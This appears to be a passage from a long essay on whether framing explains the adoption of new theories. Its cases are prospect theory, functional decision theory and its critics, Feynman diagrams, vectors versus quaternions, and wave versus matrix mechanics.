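Framing made the dispute over category theory as a foundation worse than it had to be. The phrase "category theory as a foundation" covered at least three proposals: a new set of axioms for sets, a category of categories, and an unlimited theory that turned out to be impossible. An objection to one could therefore look like an objection to them all. Leinster's restatement suggests that the first would have met less resistance if people had heard it from the start as a proposal about sets and functions. It might also have attracted less attention, since new axioms for familiar facts are not very exciting. *One Mathematic(s) or Many?* nonetheless credits the work on foundations with simplifying many categorical concepts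 and helping people apply them, particularly in computer science.

Some philosophers have returned to something like the original framing. *The Importance of Developing a Foundation for Naive Category Theory* (2015) attributes to Elaine Landry the view that category theory is the language of mathematics, and that it neither needs set theory as a foundation nor provides one itself. Someone with this view can accept everything Eilenberg, Steenrod and Grothendieck did with categories and still reject Lawvere's proposal.

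## How have new decision theories been presented against expected utility and causal decision theory?

A theory of decision can make *descriptive* claims about what people will choose and *normative* claims about what they should choose. Economists long used expected utility for both. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory* as a better descriptive theory but did not challenge expected utility as a normative one. By 2006 their paper was the second most cited economics paper published between 1970 and 2002, according to a count in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics* (Starmer and Sugden, 2025).

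Functional decision theory is purely normative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment group, presented it in 2017 as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, which philosophers had been debating since the 1970s. It has gained much less acceptance.

### Three thousand for certain

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to make two choices between imaginary gambles. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was about a month's income for a family.

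| Choice | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 with a chance of 80% | 20% |
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| Second | 4,000 with a chance of 20% | 65% |
| Second | 3,000 with a chance of 25% | 35% |

Each majority choice looks sensible, but no utility function fits both. Let u(x) be the utility of winning x, with u(0) = 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain 3,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Someone who takes the 20% chance of 4,000 must have 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000). Multiplying this by 4 gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Assuming that people dislike risk doesn't remove the contradiction, because the argument works for any u.

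The French economist Maurice Allais had published choices of this kind in 1953, and professionals make them too. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two pairs of bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In the first pair, both bets paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. The second pair was the same except that both bets paid nothing in that case. This change shouldn't affect the choice under expected utility theory, because it lowers the expected utility of both bets by the same amount. But 68% of the managers preferred the safer bet in the first pair, 77% preferred the riskier one in the second, and 53% made both of these choices.

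Prospect theory explains the switch by replacing each probability p with a *decision weight*, π(p), and each utility with a value, v(x). A gamble with two possible prizes is worth

V = π(p₁) v(x₁) + π(p₂) v(x₂)

The curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 give chances of 80%, 25% and 20% weights of about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26, and give certainty a weight of 1. If winning 4,000 has a value of 1, winning 3,000 has a value of about 0.78. The certain 3,000 then beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.78 to 0.61, while the 20% chance of 4,000 beats the 25% chance of 3,000 by 0.26 to 0.23. The curves fit both majority choices because going from 80% to certainty adds much more weight than going from 20% to 25%.

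The theory's other change is that v applies to gains and losses, while economists had usually applied utility to a person's total wealth. *Misbehaving*, Thaler's memoir of behavioural economics, reports a pair of questions that shows the difference. One group imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. The other group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. But 72% of the first group took the sure thing, compared with 36% of the second.

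### "A completely meaningless term"

The draft of the paper that Thaler first read was called "Value Theory". He later asked Kahneman why the name had changed. Kahneman answered that "value theory" was misleading and that they had decided on "a completely meaningless term", which would acquire a meaning if the theory happened to become important.

Economists and philosophers already used "value theory" for other subjects, including the theory of prices and the theory of what is good. The name also left out the decision weights, which largely explain the choice between 3,000 and 4,000. "Prospect" wasn't quite meaningless, since it was the paper's word for a gamble, but an outsider would learn very little from it.

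Thaler's case suggests that the name mattered less than the contents. He became one of the theory's most influential supporters in economics, and Kahneman called him the founding father of the field. Yet the draft that won him over still had the discarded name. He recalls being struck at once by the distinction between normative and descriptive theories and by a graph of v, which is steeper for losses than for gains.

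### Playing by the rules

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory kept the weighted sum of expected utility, so an economist could see at a glance what had changed. If the decision weight π(p) equals the probability p and the value function v measures the utility of total wealth, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Kahneman thought prospect theory's form had got it admitted to economics. In his Nobel autobiography, *Biographical*, Kahneman (2002) writes that every social science has "ritual tests of competence" that let insiders ignore outsiders' work. In his view, these tests mostly check style and technique and have "little or nothing to do with substance". Economists had such a test, and prospect theory passed it. In a later interview that Starmer and Sugden quote, he said the theory was acceptable because it was "a pretty good theory in a very limited domain", and important because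 of a few ideas such as *loss aversion*, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please.

Economists could accept prospect theory without changing their minds about rationality. Thaler compares expected utility to Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose two mile-long pieces of railway track lie end to end with their outer ends nailed down. Each expands by an inch, so they rise in the middle like a drawbridge. Most people guess that they rise about two inches. The theorem gives the right answer, 29.7 feet, but it predicts people's guesses badly. On this view, economists need expected utility to describe rational choice and prospect theory to predict what people actually choose.

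The 1979 paper presented its challenge to expected utility in reassuring terms. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that the paper refuted expected utility as a way of predicting choices, but also called departures from it "normatively unacceptable" and argued that people would normally correct them if they could. Starmer and Sugden suspect that a critical referee prompted the second claim, which Tversky and Kahneman withdrew in 1992, in which case part of the framing came from the journal.

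Earlier alternatives to expected utility contained most of the parts of prospect theory. In 1952 Harry Markowitz defined utility over changes in wealth, and Kahneman recalls that he and Tversky took up the idea after Tversky remembered Markowitz's paper. Allais explained his own paradox in 1953, and Jagdish Handa published a theory in 1977 that transformed probabilities. Kahneman considered this tradition very different from his own, because he thought these economists had tried to "bend the rules of rational choice" to make people's choices rational. Starmer and Sugden, who developed such theories themselves, disagree. They show that Markowitz and Handa presented their theories mainly as accounts of what people do, and that Allais used "rational" to mean something like "reasonable and prudent".

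So the sharp distinction between describing choices and justifying them was partly a matter of presentation, but it can't explain the whole difference in influence. The economist Barberis credits the 1979 paper with gathering simple, compelling demonstrations that people violate expected utility and offering a model that captured them. No earlier theory had combined the two. The paper also reported a surprising new result, that people's attitudes to risk reverse when gains become losses.

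### A repair, and what it cost

The original formula could rate a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and a separate 10% chance of $99 above a 20% chance of $100, though nobody should prefer it. This happens because the formula gives small probabilities too much weight, and the split gamble contains two of them. On the 1992 curve, a 20% chance has a weight of 0.261 and a 10% chance has a weight of 0.186. If value is proportional to money, the split gamble is worth 18.6 + 18.4 = 37.0, while the 20% chance of $100 is worth 26.1.

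Kahneman and Tversky first dealt with this by adding an earlier stage in which people simplify the options and discard any they notice are worse in every respect. In 1992 they instead adopted a solution that the economist John Quiggin had proposed ten years earlier. It ranks the prizes from best to worst and gives each one only the weight it adds to the total. The $100 prize in the second gamble keeps its weight of 0.186, but the $99 prize gets 0.261 − 0.186 = 0.075. The gamble is then worth 18.6 + 7.4 = 26.0, slightly less than the first, as it should be. The new version also works for any number of prizes, while the old one covered only gambles with at most two nonzero prizes.

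Tversky and Kahneman presented their new version of prospect theory as an improvement to the existing theory. They had first called the paper "Cumulative Prospect Theory", and the published title, "Advances in Prospect Theory", puts more emphasis on continuity. They explained that many theorists were reluctant to give up the principle that nobody chooses a plainly worse option. But people do choose a worse option when the wording hides that it is worse, and Tversky and Kahneman admitted that their new version could no longer explain this.

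Starmer later ran an experiment in which people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The 1979 theory predicted such cycles, but the 1992 version ruled them out. When Starmer and Sugden teased Kahneman about this in 1999, he seemed pleased and answered, "That was Amos". He told them he had always liked the simplifying stage, and that Tversky had been too eager to appeal to economists. They recalled this conversation 26 years later, and Tversky had already died and couldn't give his side. But it suggests that the demand for a respectable form changed the theory's mathematics as well as its presentation, and made it worse at predicting some choices.

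### A million dollars or nothing

Philosophers argue about a different part of expected utility. The physicist William Newcomb devised the central example, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

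Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. *Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

It therefore recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act causes. Your choice can't change what the predictor did yesterday, so the opaque box has the same probability p of being full whatever you do. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is always $1,000 better.

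In *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz says the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that doing so guarantees you an extra $1,000. A subtler argument imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, you know you would prefer to take both boxes if you had her information.

Newcomb's problem came to define the rivalry between evidential and causal decision theory because it separates two readings of "if" that nearly always agree. Both theories give the same answer about whether to carry an umbrella, for example, since carrying one neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between maximising expected utility and taking an act that does better whatever the facts turn out to be, two principles that both seemed obviously right. Around 1980 David Lewis and other philosophers developed causal decision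 theory in detail, and Newcomb's problem was the standard case for explaining why it was needed. It began as a toy example, but decades of papers made it an established problem in decision theory.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential calculation favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the predictor doesn't need to be nearly perfect. This makes the story more plausible, but it doesn't persuade a causal decision theorist, who would take both boxes at any accuracy.

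Supporters of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem have always pointed out that people who take one box usually end up richer. Lewis replied in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that the predictor had in effect set aside the million for people who choose irrationally. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty never had a chance to get the million that day. The two sides were therefore already disagreeing about how to measure success well before functional decision theory.

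Evidential decision theory has its own standard counterexample, the *smoking lesion*. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. This makes smoking evidence of cancer, so evidential decision theory seems to imply that one should not smoke, even though quitting would not remove the lesion. Its defenders reply that a person who notices their own craving already has this evidence, and that smoking adds nothing to it.

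### The output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that you treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The three theories can be written in nearly the same way. Let V be the value of the outcome, and let do(X = a) mean setting X to a from outside, without changing anything that X doesn't affect. Each theory picks the option a that maximises one of these averages:

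- Evidential: E[V | act = a]
- Causal: E[V | do(act = a)]
- Functional: E[V | do(f = a)]

Here f is the function the agent uses to decide. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor made its forecast by working out what f would return. Changing the output of f therefore changes both the forecast and the choice, even though the choice doesn't cause the forecast, so an agent following functional decision theory takes one box. In the smoking lesion, the output of f has no effect on who has a lesion, so the agent smokes.

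In a third example, *Parfit's hitchhiker*, you are stranded in the desert. A driver who is excellent at judging people will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. Once you are in town, paying can't cause the rescue and gives you no new evidence about it. Causal and evidential decision theorists would therefore keep the money, and the driver, foreseeing this, leaves them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver takes them to town.

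| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | gives up smoking | smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | stays in the desert | stays in the desert | gets to town |

"Functional Decision Theory" mainly argues that a single simple rule does at least as well as causal and evidential decision theory on every problem it compares. Yudkowsky and Soares say the rule can "maximize wealth" in a range of problems where the other two theories do badly. This presents the theory as a replacement for both, and the paper's subtitle calls it "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality".

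The name had changed twice by then. Yudkowsky had called his version *timeless decision theory*, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) still cites. Wei Dai had proposed a related theory, *updateless decision theory*, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. "Updateless" means that the agent settles on the best plan before learning which situation it is in, and keeps to it afterwards. In the desert, it would decide to pay, and it wouldn't reconsider in town. The earlier names describe what the theory leaves out, and they could easily strike a philosopher as odd. "Functional" fits better beside "causal" and "evidential", since all three words describe the connection between a choice and an outcome that the theory counts. But there is no sign that the new name won over many philosophers, and their published objections concern other things.

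### Better off by what measure?

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. Schwarz then published his report, which LessWrong reproduced as *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. He wanted to explain why the theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy", and treated his reasons for thinking it wrong as a separate matter.

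He began with the claim, which he called standard lore, that it is sometimes better to be irrational. For example, suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost you $10,000. Causal decision theory advises paying. But a blackmailer who knows that you would refuse has no reason to threaten you, so you would be better off as someone who refuses. Functional decision theory recommends refusing when the blackmailer has predicted your response.

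Which theory does better depends on the comparison. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $10,000. Among all people, those known to refuse do better because they rarely receive a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares use the second comparison. A causal decision theorist would use the first, because it holds the situation fixed and varies only the choice. The examples therefore presuppose the disputed measure of success, much as Lewis had said about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz also thought an agent could get the same benefits while following causal decision theory. If it cared about revenge or about keeping promises, it would also refuse blackmailers and pay the driver.

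He also offered a counterexample. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommends against having children, the man might never have existed. Because he prefers a miserable life to none, the theory recommends having the child, even though he already exists.

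The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a starker example, called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill you painfully if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that you would take the right one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You can see the bomb and a note saying that the predictor expected you to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box.

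The reasoning is the same as in the hitchhiker case. People disposed to go right always pay $100. People disposed to go left pay nothing, and die only if the predictor makes a mistake, which happens once in 10²⁴ cases. Going left is therefore the better policy unless death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you know the bomb is there and are choosing between dying and paying $100, not between policies.

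He also objected that the theory's advice changes abruptly. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates you, functional decision theory recommends taking one box. If the predictor relies on a trait that happens to go with one-boxing, such as nationality, your decision function's output doesn't affect the prediction, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. The advice differs even if the two predictors are equally accurate, and many real predictors would be somewhere in between.

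Supporters of functional decision theory have mostly accepted its verdicts and rejected the critics' standard. They say that an agent who would take the left box almost never meets the bomb, so critics are judging the theory by a case that its followers can expect never to see. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* goes through Schwarz's criticisms one by one and calls several unfair or wrong. A commenter there argues that "winning agents" refuse blackmail and do have the child in Schwarz's example. Another LessWrong reader declined to reply on Schwarz's blog because they thought he was confused about the theory. The critics can reply that what counts as "winning" is itself in dispute.

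A different objection concerns the mathematics. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 8 = 56. To compare two options, functional decision theory has to suppose that the function returns something it doesn't, which is like supposing that 7 × 8 = 54. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks how other necessary facts would then be different, such as whether 7 × 9 would also change. Causal decision theory has to suppose only that you act differently, which is much less strange. Better examples can't answer this objection. Supporters of functional decision theory have acknowledged that a full version needs an account of such suppositions, and that they don't yet have one.

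### An appointment in Aleppo

Soares also presented the theory in "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. The title refers to a puzzle that philosophers had discussed since 1978. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay or travel to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where you will be and arranged to be there, and his predictions are almost always right.

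Causal decision theory's recommendation is unstable in this case. Suppose surviving adds 1,000 to your utility and the journey subtracts 1, and let p be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying has an expected utility of 1,000(1 − p), and leaving has 1,000p − 1. If you are inclined to stay, p is close to 1 and leaving looks far better. Once you decide to leave, p falls towards 0 and staying looks better. You can settle only at p = 0.5005, where the two are equal. Functional decision theory takes into account that Death's prediction will match your decision wherever you go. Since you will almost certainly die in either city, it recommends staying to avoid the journey.

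Many causal decision theorists already regarded this as a difficulty and had proposed repairs, so Levinstein and Soares could begin from a problem their opponents admitted. Greenland and colleagues had done the same with the epidemiologists' checklist for confounders. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a committed two-boxer sees nothing to fix. Evidential decision theory also advises staying in Damascus, so Levinstein and Soares needed other examples against it. They still argued that both theories were wrong, and their central rule was the one in the 2017 paper.

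*The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in the field, published it in 2020. Since the first paper was rejected, the two are the closest thing here to a comparison of two framings of the same theory. But Levinstein was an academic philosopher who knew what referees expect, the papers had different editors and referees, and the second was much shorter. Schwarz had also been willing to see the first accepted after more work. The choice of puzzle probably helped, but nobody can tell how much.

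Publication didn't settle much either. MacAskill had read a version of the Damascus paper before he wrote his critique, but he still described a long-running gap between the rationalist community around LessWrong, where many people take the theory very seriously, and academic decision theorists, who don't.

### How philosophers vote

The PhilPapers surveys ask professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. In 2009, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one box, and 47% gave another answer, such as not knowing the problem well enough. In 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% one box. Both figures may have risen partly because the survey changed how it handled people who weren't familiar with a question. Specialists in decision theory favour two boxes more strongly than philosophers overall.

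Many philosophers therefore support one-boxing, but this doesn't tell us how many accept functional decision theory, since a one-boxer may be an evidential decision theorist or have no theory at all. In "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" (2011), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that even causal decision theorists should take one box. He presented this as a repair to causal decision theory rather than a new rival.

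Other academics, including Christopher Meacham, Edward McClennen and Justin Fisher, had worked on related ideas, such as choosing a disposition or binding oneself to a plan. By 2022 Schwarz was citing the 2017 paper in the same list as their work and Spohn's. So at least one of the theory's critics treats it as part of an academic discussion, though that is very different from adopting it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse in which both sides "have planted their flags". It proposes presenting the theory as an account of commitment. Causal decision theorists already agree that the hitchhiker should promise to pay if she can make the promise binding, since the promise would cause the rescue. They disagree with the theory's supporters only about what she should do in town if she never bound herself. A reader could therefore accept much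 of what supporters say about the hitchhiker while keeping causal decision theory for single choices. Supporters who think the theory gives the right answer even without a commitment would find this framing too weak.

### What readers had to give up

These two cases are weak evidence that a modest framing works and an ambitious one fails, because one theory describes how people choose and the other advises them how to choose. Anyone can test a descriptive theory by asking people to choose between gambles, and even an economist who favors expected utility has to explain why 80% of them took the 3,000. No experiment can show that people should take one box. If researchers ran the problem with real people and a good predictor, the one-boxers would end up richer, but causal decision theorists have expected that since 1981, so the result wouldn't refute their theory.

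Prospect theory was also more complete than functional decision theory. Economists could use its formula immediately, at least for simple gambles. Functional decision theory still lacks a general way to work out what else would be different if a function had a different output. Academic philosophers could have rejected it for that reason even if its examples had been perfect.

Comparisons between theories of the same kind are more informative about framing. Allais, Markowitz and Handa offered descriptive theories that shared many parts of prospect theory, but they had less influence than Kahneman and Tversky. "Functional Decision Theory" (2017) and "Cheating Death in Damascus" (2020) presented the same normative theory, and the second, which started from an accepted puzzle, appeared in a leading journal. In both comparisons, the more successful authors kept closer to what their readers already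 believed or worried about. But Kahneman and Tversky also had new experimental results, and "Cheating Death in Damascus" had the advantage of a co-author from the field.

Yudkowsky and Soares could have made a weaker claim by presenting their theory as an answer to the question of which kind of agent will do best over its whole life. People who design AI systems can reasonably ask that question, and even Schwarz accepts that a well-designed agent should refuse blackmail. This framing would have avoided much of the argument over what is rational for an agent who can already see the bomb. But they believed that theirs was the right theory of rational choice, and the weaker framing would have left out the claim they most wanted philosophers to accept.

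## How much of adoption is explained by things other than framing?

Most of the cases so far can be explained by something other than framing. The builders of Pathfinder had a working system to show, and economists' standards of evidence had changed by the time regression discontinuity caught on. Three episodes from mathematical physics are documented well enough to test such explanations one at a time. Feynman diagrams spread mainly through personal teaching, vectors replaced quaternions largely because they suited people working on electricity, and wave mechanics used mathematics that physicists already knew. Framing probably explains less than these other causes in all three episodes, though its effect is surprisingly hard to separate from theirs.

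### Twelve theorists in one office

In the spring of 1948, at a private meeting of theorists in Pennsylvania, Richard Feynman presented a new way to calculate in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. In this theory, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and they can exchange any number. Each extra photon makes a term in the calculation about 137 times smaller, so a physicist can ignore exchanges of more than a few photons. But a student who tried to calculate even the first round of corrections in the 1930s ended up with hundreds of terms.

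Feynman drew each possibility as a diagram, with straight lines for electrons and wavy ones for photons. Every piece of the diagram stands for a factor in a formula. Write B for an electron travelling between two points, C for a photon doing the same, and eD for a junction where an electron emits or absorbs a photon. An electron that emits a photon, bounces off an outside field and then reabsorbs the photon passes through three junctions, so its diagram becomes

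e³ · D · B(1,0) · D · B(0,2) · D · C(1,2)

added up over all the places where the photon could start and finish. The physicist draws every possible diagram, writes down its formula and adds the results. Two electrons exchanging two photons need nine diagrams.

Feynman's talk was a failure. It came late in the day, after a very long lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had his own method without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked in exasperation what the rules were, since Feynman had given only examples. Hans Bethe, his senior colleague at Cornell and an expert on the theory, needed repeated coaching afterwards.

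In two 1949 papers, Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had talked at length with both Feynman and Schwinger that year, supplied what was missing. The papers gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into formulas, derived those rules from first principles, and proved that the methods of Feynman, Schwinger and the Japanese physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga were mathematically equivalent. Both came out months before Feynman's own papers and gave anyone with access to a library a good introduction.

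Almost all early users of Feynman diagrams learned them through personal contact. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, the historian Kaiser (2005) traced the 114 authors who used the diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. More than four-fifths of the articles came from young researchers whom Dyson had taught at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, or from people they went on to teach. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. Dyson and the 11 other junior theorists who arrived at the Institute with him shared one office for much of their first autumn because their building wasn't finished. One of Dyson's first converts advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody from the Princeton group worked, to change his topic or leave graduate school.

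This doesn't quite prove that contact caused the adoption, because a young theorist who liked such problems was likely to pass through Princeton anyway. Soviet physicists offer a partial check, since they took up the diagrams at a similar pace only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s. The Cold War must have obstructed more than conversation, but Kaiser's account would predict the delay.

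Dyson's proof that Feynman's diagrams were equivalent to Schwinger's method gave physicists grounds to trust answers from the diagrams. But it gave physicists fluent in Schwinger's method no reason to switch, because it showed that their method was already correct. More than 80% of the authors who used the diagrams were students or postdoctoral researchers when they began using them, and older physicists mostly didn't retrain. Schwinger later said that the diagrams had "brought computation to the masses" and called them "pedagogy, not physics".

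The mathematical case for the diagrams doesn't explain how people used them either. Fewer than 20% of the articles did the kind of calculation Feynman had designed the diagrams for. More than half concerned nuclear particles, whose interactions have a strength between 7 and 57, compared with 1/137 for the electron. At a strength of 10, each further exchange makes a term ten times larger, so there is no safe point to stop adding terms. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Physicists kept using the diagrams anyway and adapted them to their own work, and students drew them the way their teachers did. Physicists at Columbia kept to Dyson's translation rules, some at Rochester treated the diagrams as pictures of collisions, and a group at Berkeley hoped to throw out the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

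Personal teaching also includes some framing, since a teacher chooses comparisons and examples and can change them when a student looks lost. Kaiser's evidence counts against the narrower idea that a well-written introduction is enough.

### Two products from one

William Rowan Hamilton invented quaternions in Dublin in 1843, after thirteen years of looking for numbers that would describe three-dimensional space. A quaternion has the form a + xi + yj + zk, where i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k, jk = i and ki = j. Reversing the order changes the sign, so ji = −k. If a is zero, what remains is an arrow in space, and two arrows multiply like this:

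(2i + j)(3i + 4j) = 6i² + 8ij + 3ji + 4j² = −10 + 5k

The number in the answer, −10, is minus the *dot product*, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If the first arrow is a force and the second is how far and in which direction an object moves, the dot product is the work done. The other part of the answer, 5k, is the *cross product*. If the first arrow is a lever and the second is a force on its end, the cross product is the twist. Physicists often want one of these quantities but rarely want their sum.

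Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside both met quaternions in James Clerk Maxwell's treatise on electricity and magnetism. Gibbs began teaching vector analysis at Yale in 1879, and Heaviside began using vectors in his electrical papers in 1883. In a letter quoted in Crowe's *A History of Vector Analysis* (2002), Gibbs recalled seeing that the scalar and vector parts of the quaternion product were both important, but that joining them into one product added nothing useful for geometry. He made them separate products and chose the sign of the dot product so that a vector's product with itself is positive. Heaviside did the same independently. He also couldn't see why the square of a vector should be negative. By Hamilton's rules, (3i + 4j)² = −25, so the formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the velocity, needs an extra minus sign.

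Electromagnetism made the split particularly convenient. Hamilton's successor, the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, made much use of an operator ∇, which takes rates of change in the three directions. Applied to an electric field E, the quaternion product gives

∇E = −(divergence of E) + (curl of E)

The divergence of the electric field measures how much it spreads out from a point, and it depends on the charge there. The curl measures how much the field circulates, and it depends on how the magnetic field is changing. Maxwell's theory has a separate law for each, so someone using quaternions had to keep separating the two in the quaternion product.

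Quaternions had some advantages over vectors. One can divide by any quaternion except zero, and the bracketing of a product of three doesn't affect the result. Bracketing does matter for the cross product, since i × (i × j) = −j but (i × i) × j = 0, and neither the dot product nor the cross product allows ordinary division. Algebraists therefore had good reason to prefer Hamilton's system, but physicists seldom used the properties they gave up by adopting vectors.

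Between 1890 and 1894, twelve scientists argued fiercely over vectors and quaternions in 38 publications across eight journals. Tait called Gibbs's system a "hermaphrodite monster", and Gibbs replied tactfully that the real disagreement was about ideas and that notation mattered less. In *Vectors Versus Quaternions*, an 1893 letter to *Nature*, Heaviside declared that "a vector is not a quaternion; it never was, and never will be". He blamed the slow progress of vectors on Tait's devotion to Hamilton. Yet he also said that he had appeased Tait by denying that his own system was new and describing it as Hamilton's and Tait's with parts removed. He thus presented the same mathematics both as a correction and as a simplification. Manners can't have decided much, since the winning side included both the courteous Gibbs and the rude Heaviside. Crowe thinks the quarrel showed other scientists that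 there were several systems and that serious people cared which one they used.

The textbooks are better evidence. August Föppl's 1894 book on Maxwell's theory opened with three chapters on Heaviside's vectors and reached its sixteenth German edition in 1957. Most of the books that followed Gibbs or Heaviside up to 1910 went into later editions. Crowe considers Gibbs's presentation more sophisticated but Heaviside's more influential, because it was tied to electrical theory when that field was growing quickly.

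Attaching a formalism to a problem readers already have is partly framing, because it is a choice of example. But quaternions had suitable examples too. Tait filled his 1867 quaternion textbook with physical applications, and Maxwell used quaternions in his influential Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism. Readers who worked through these examples found that they mostly used the scalar and vector parts separately, which is a fact about the formalism rather than its framing.

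In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a system that contained much of modern vector analysis, presented in philosophical terms. The mathematician August Möbius called the book unreadable, and about 600 copies ended up as waste paper. In 1862 Grassmann tried changing only the presentation. He rewrote the book in the style of Euclid, without the philosophy, and later reported that it had attracted even less attention. The second version may also have been badly framed, since the editor of his works thought the Euclidean style was a disastrous mistake. Grassmann also had no university post and few allies. Five authors had published the picture of complex numbers as points on a plane before 1831, but almost nobody noticed until Carl Friedrich Gauss, the most famous mathematician in Europe, published it that year.

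### Strings and tables

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan produced the first successful quantum mechanics. They represented the position and momentum of a particle by infinite tables of numbers, or matrices, X and P, for which the order of multiplication matters:

XP − PX = ih/2π

Here i is the square root of −1, h is Planck's constant, and the right-hand side multiplies a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To find the energies an atom can have, one looks for tables that also make the energy table zero everywhere off its diagonal, and the diagonal entries are then the energies.

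A few months later Erwin Schrödinger described the electron by a wave, ψ, that obeys a differential equation. For an electron of mass m moving freely between two walls a distance L apart, the equation is

−(h²/8π²m) d²ψ/dx² = Eψ

The wave must be zero at the walls, so it has the form sin(nπx/L) for some whole number n, and the energy E is then n²h²/8mL². Any physicist would already have solved nearly the same problem for a violin string.

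Physicists quickly adopted Schrödinger's wave mechanics, at least in practice. Kragh (2000), in *The Early Phase of Wave Mechanics, 1926-1928*, writes that by 1927 almost everybody regarded it as the real quantum mechanics and more or less ignored the matrix version. By then Schrödinger had published a proof that the two were equivalent, but physicists mostly converted matrix results into the "more familiar language" of waves rather than the reverse. Schrödinger himself had felt repelled by the matrix algebra, and the University of Seville's *Bringing some order III* gives the unfamiliar mathematics as a main reason why people now rarely discuss matrix mechanics.

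Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because wave mechanics was also the better tool. Wolfgang Pauli and Dirac had already derived the hydrogen spectrum without it, but many colleagues found their derivations inelegant, and only the wave method made it easy to calculate how bright each spectral line should be. Even some physicists who had helped develop matrix mechanics, and knew it as well as anyone, switched to wave mechanics. But they too had learned differential equations first, and the wave equation was easy to use partly because mathematicians had spent generations learning to solve similar ones. Some of a new formalism's apparent merit therefore comes from earlier work on related formalisms.

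The episode also shows that physicists could adopt a formalism without accepting its author's presentation of it. Schrödinger offered them an atom they could picture, with the electron as a compact packet of waves. Heisenberg told Pauli in June 1926 that he found the physical part of the theory "disgusting" and that its greatest result was a way to calculate matrix elements, according to MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics*. That same month, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz pointed out to Schrödinger that such packets couldn't represent electrons orbiting in an atom. Schrödinger soon stopped stressing the picture, and most physicists didn't accept his interpretation of the waves but kept using his equation. The picture may have won him some early readers, but adoption didn't depend on it for long.

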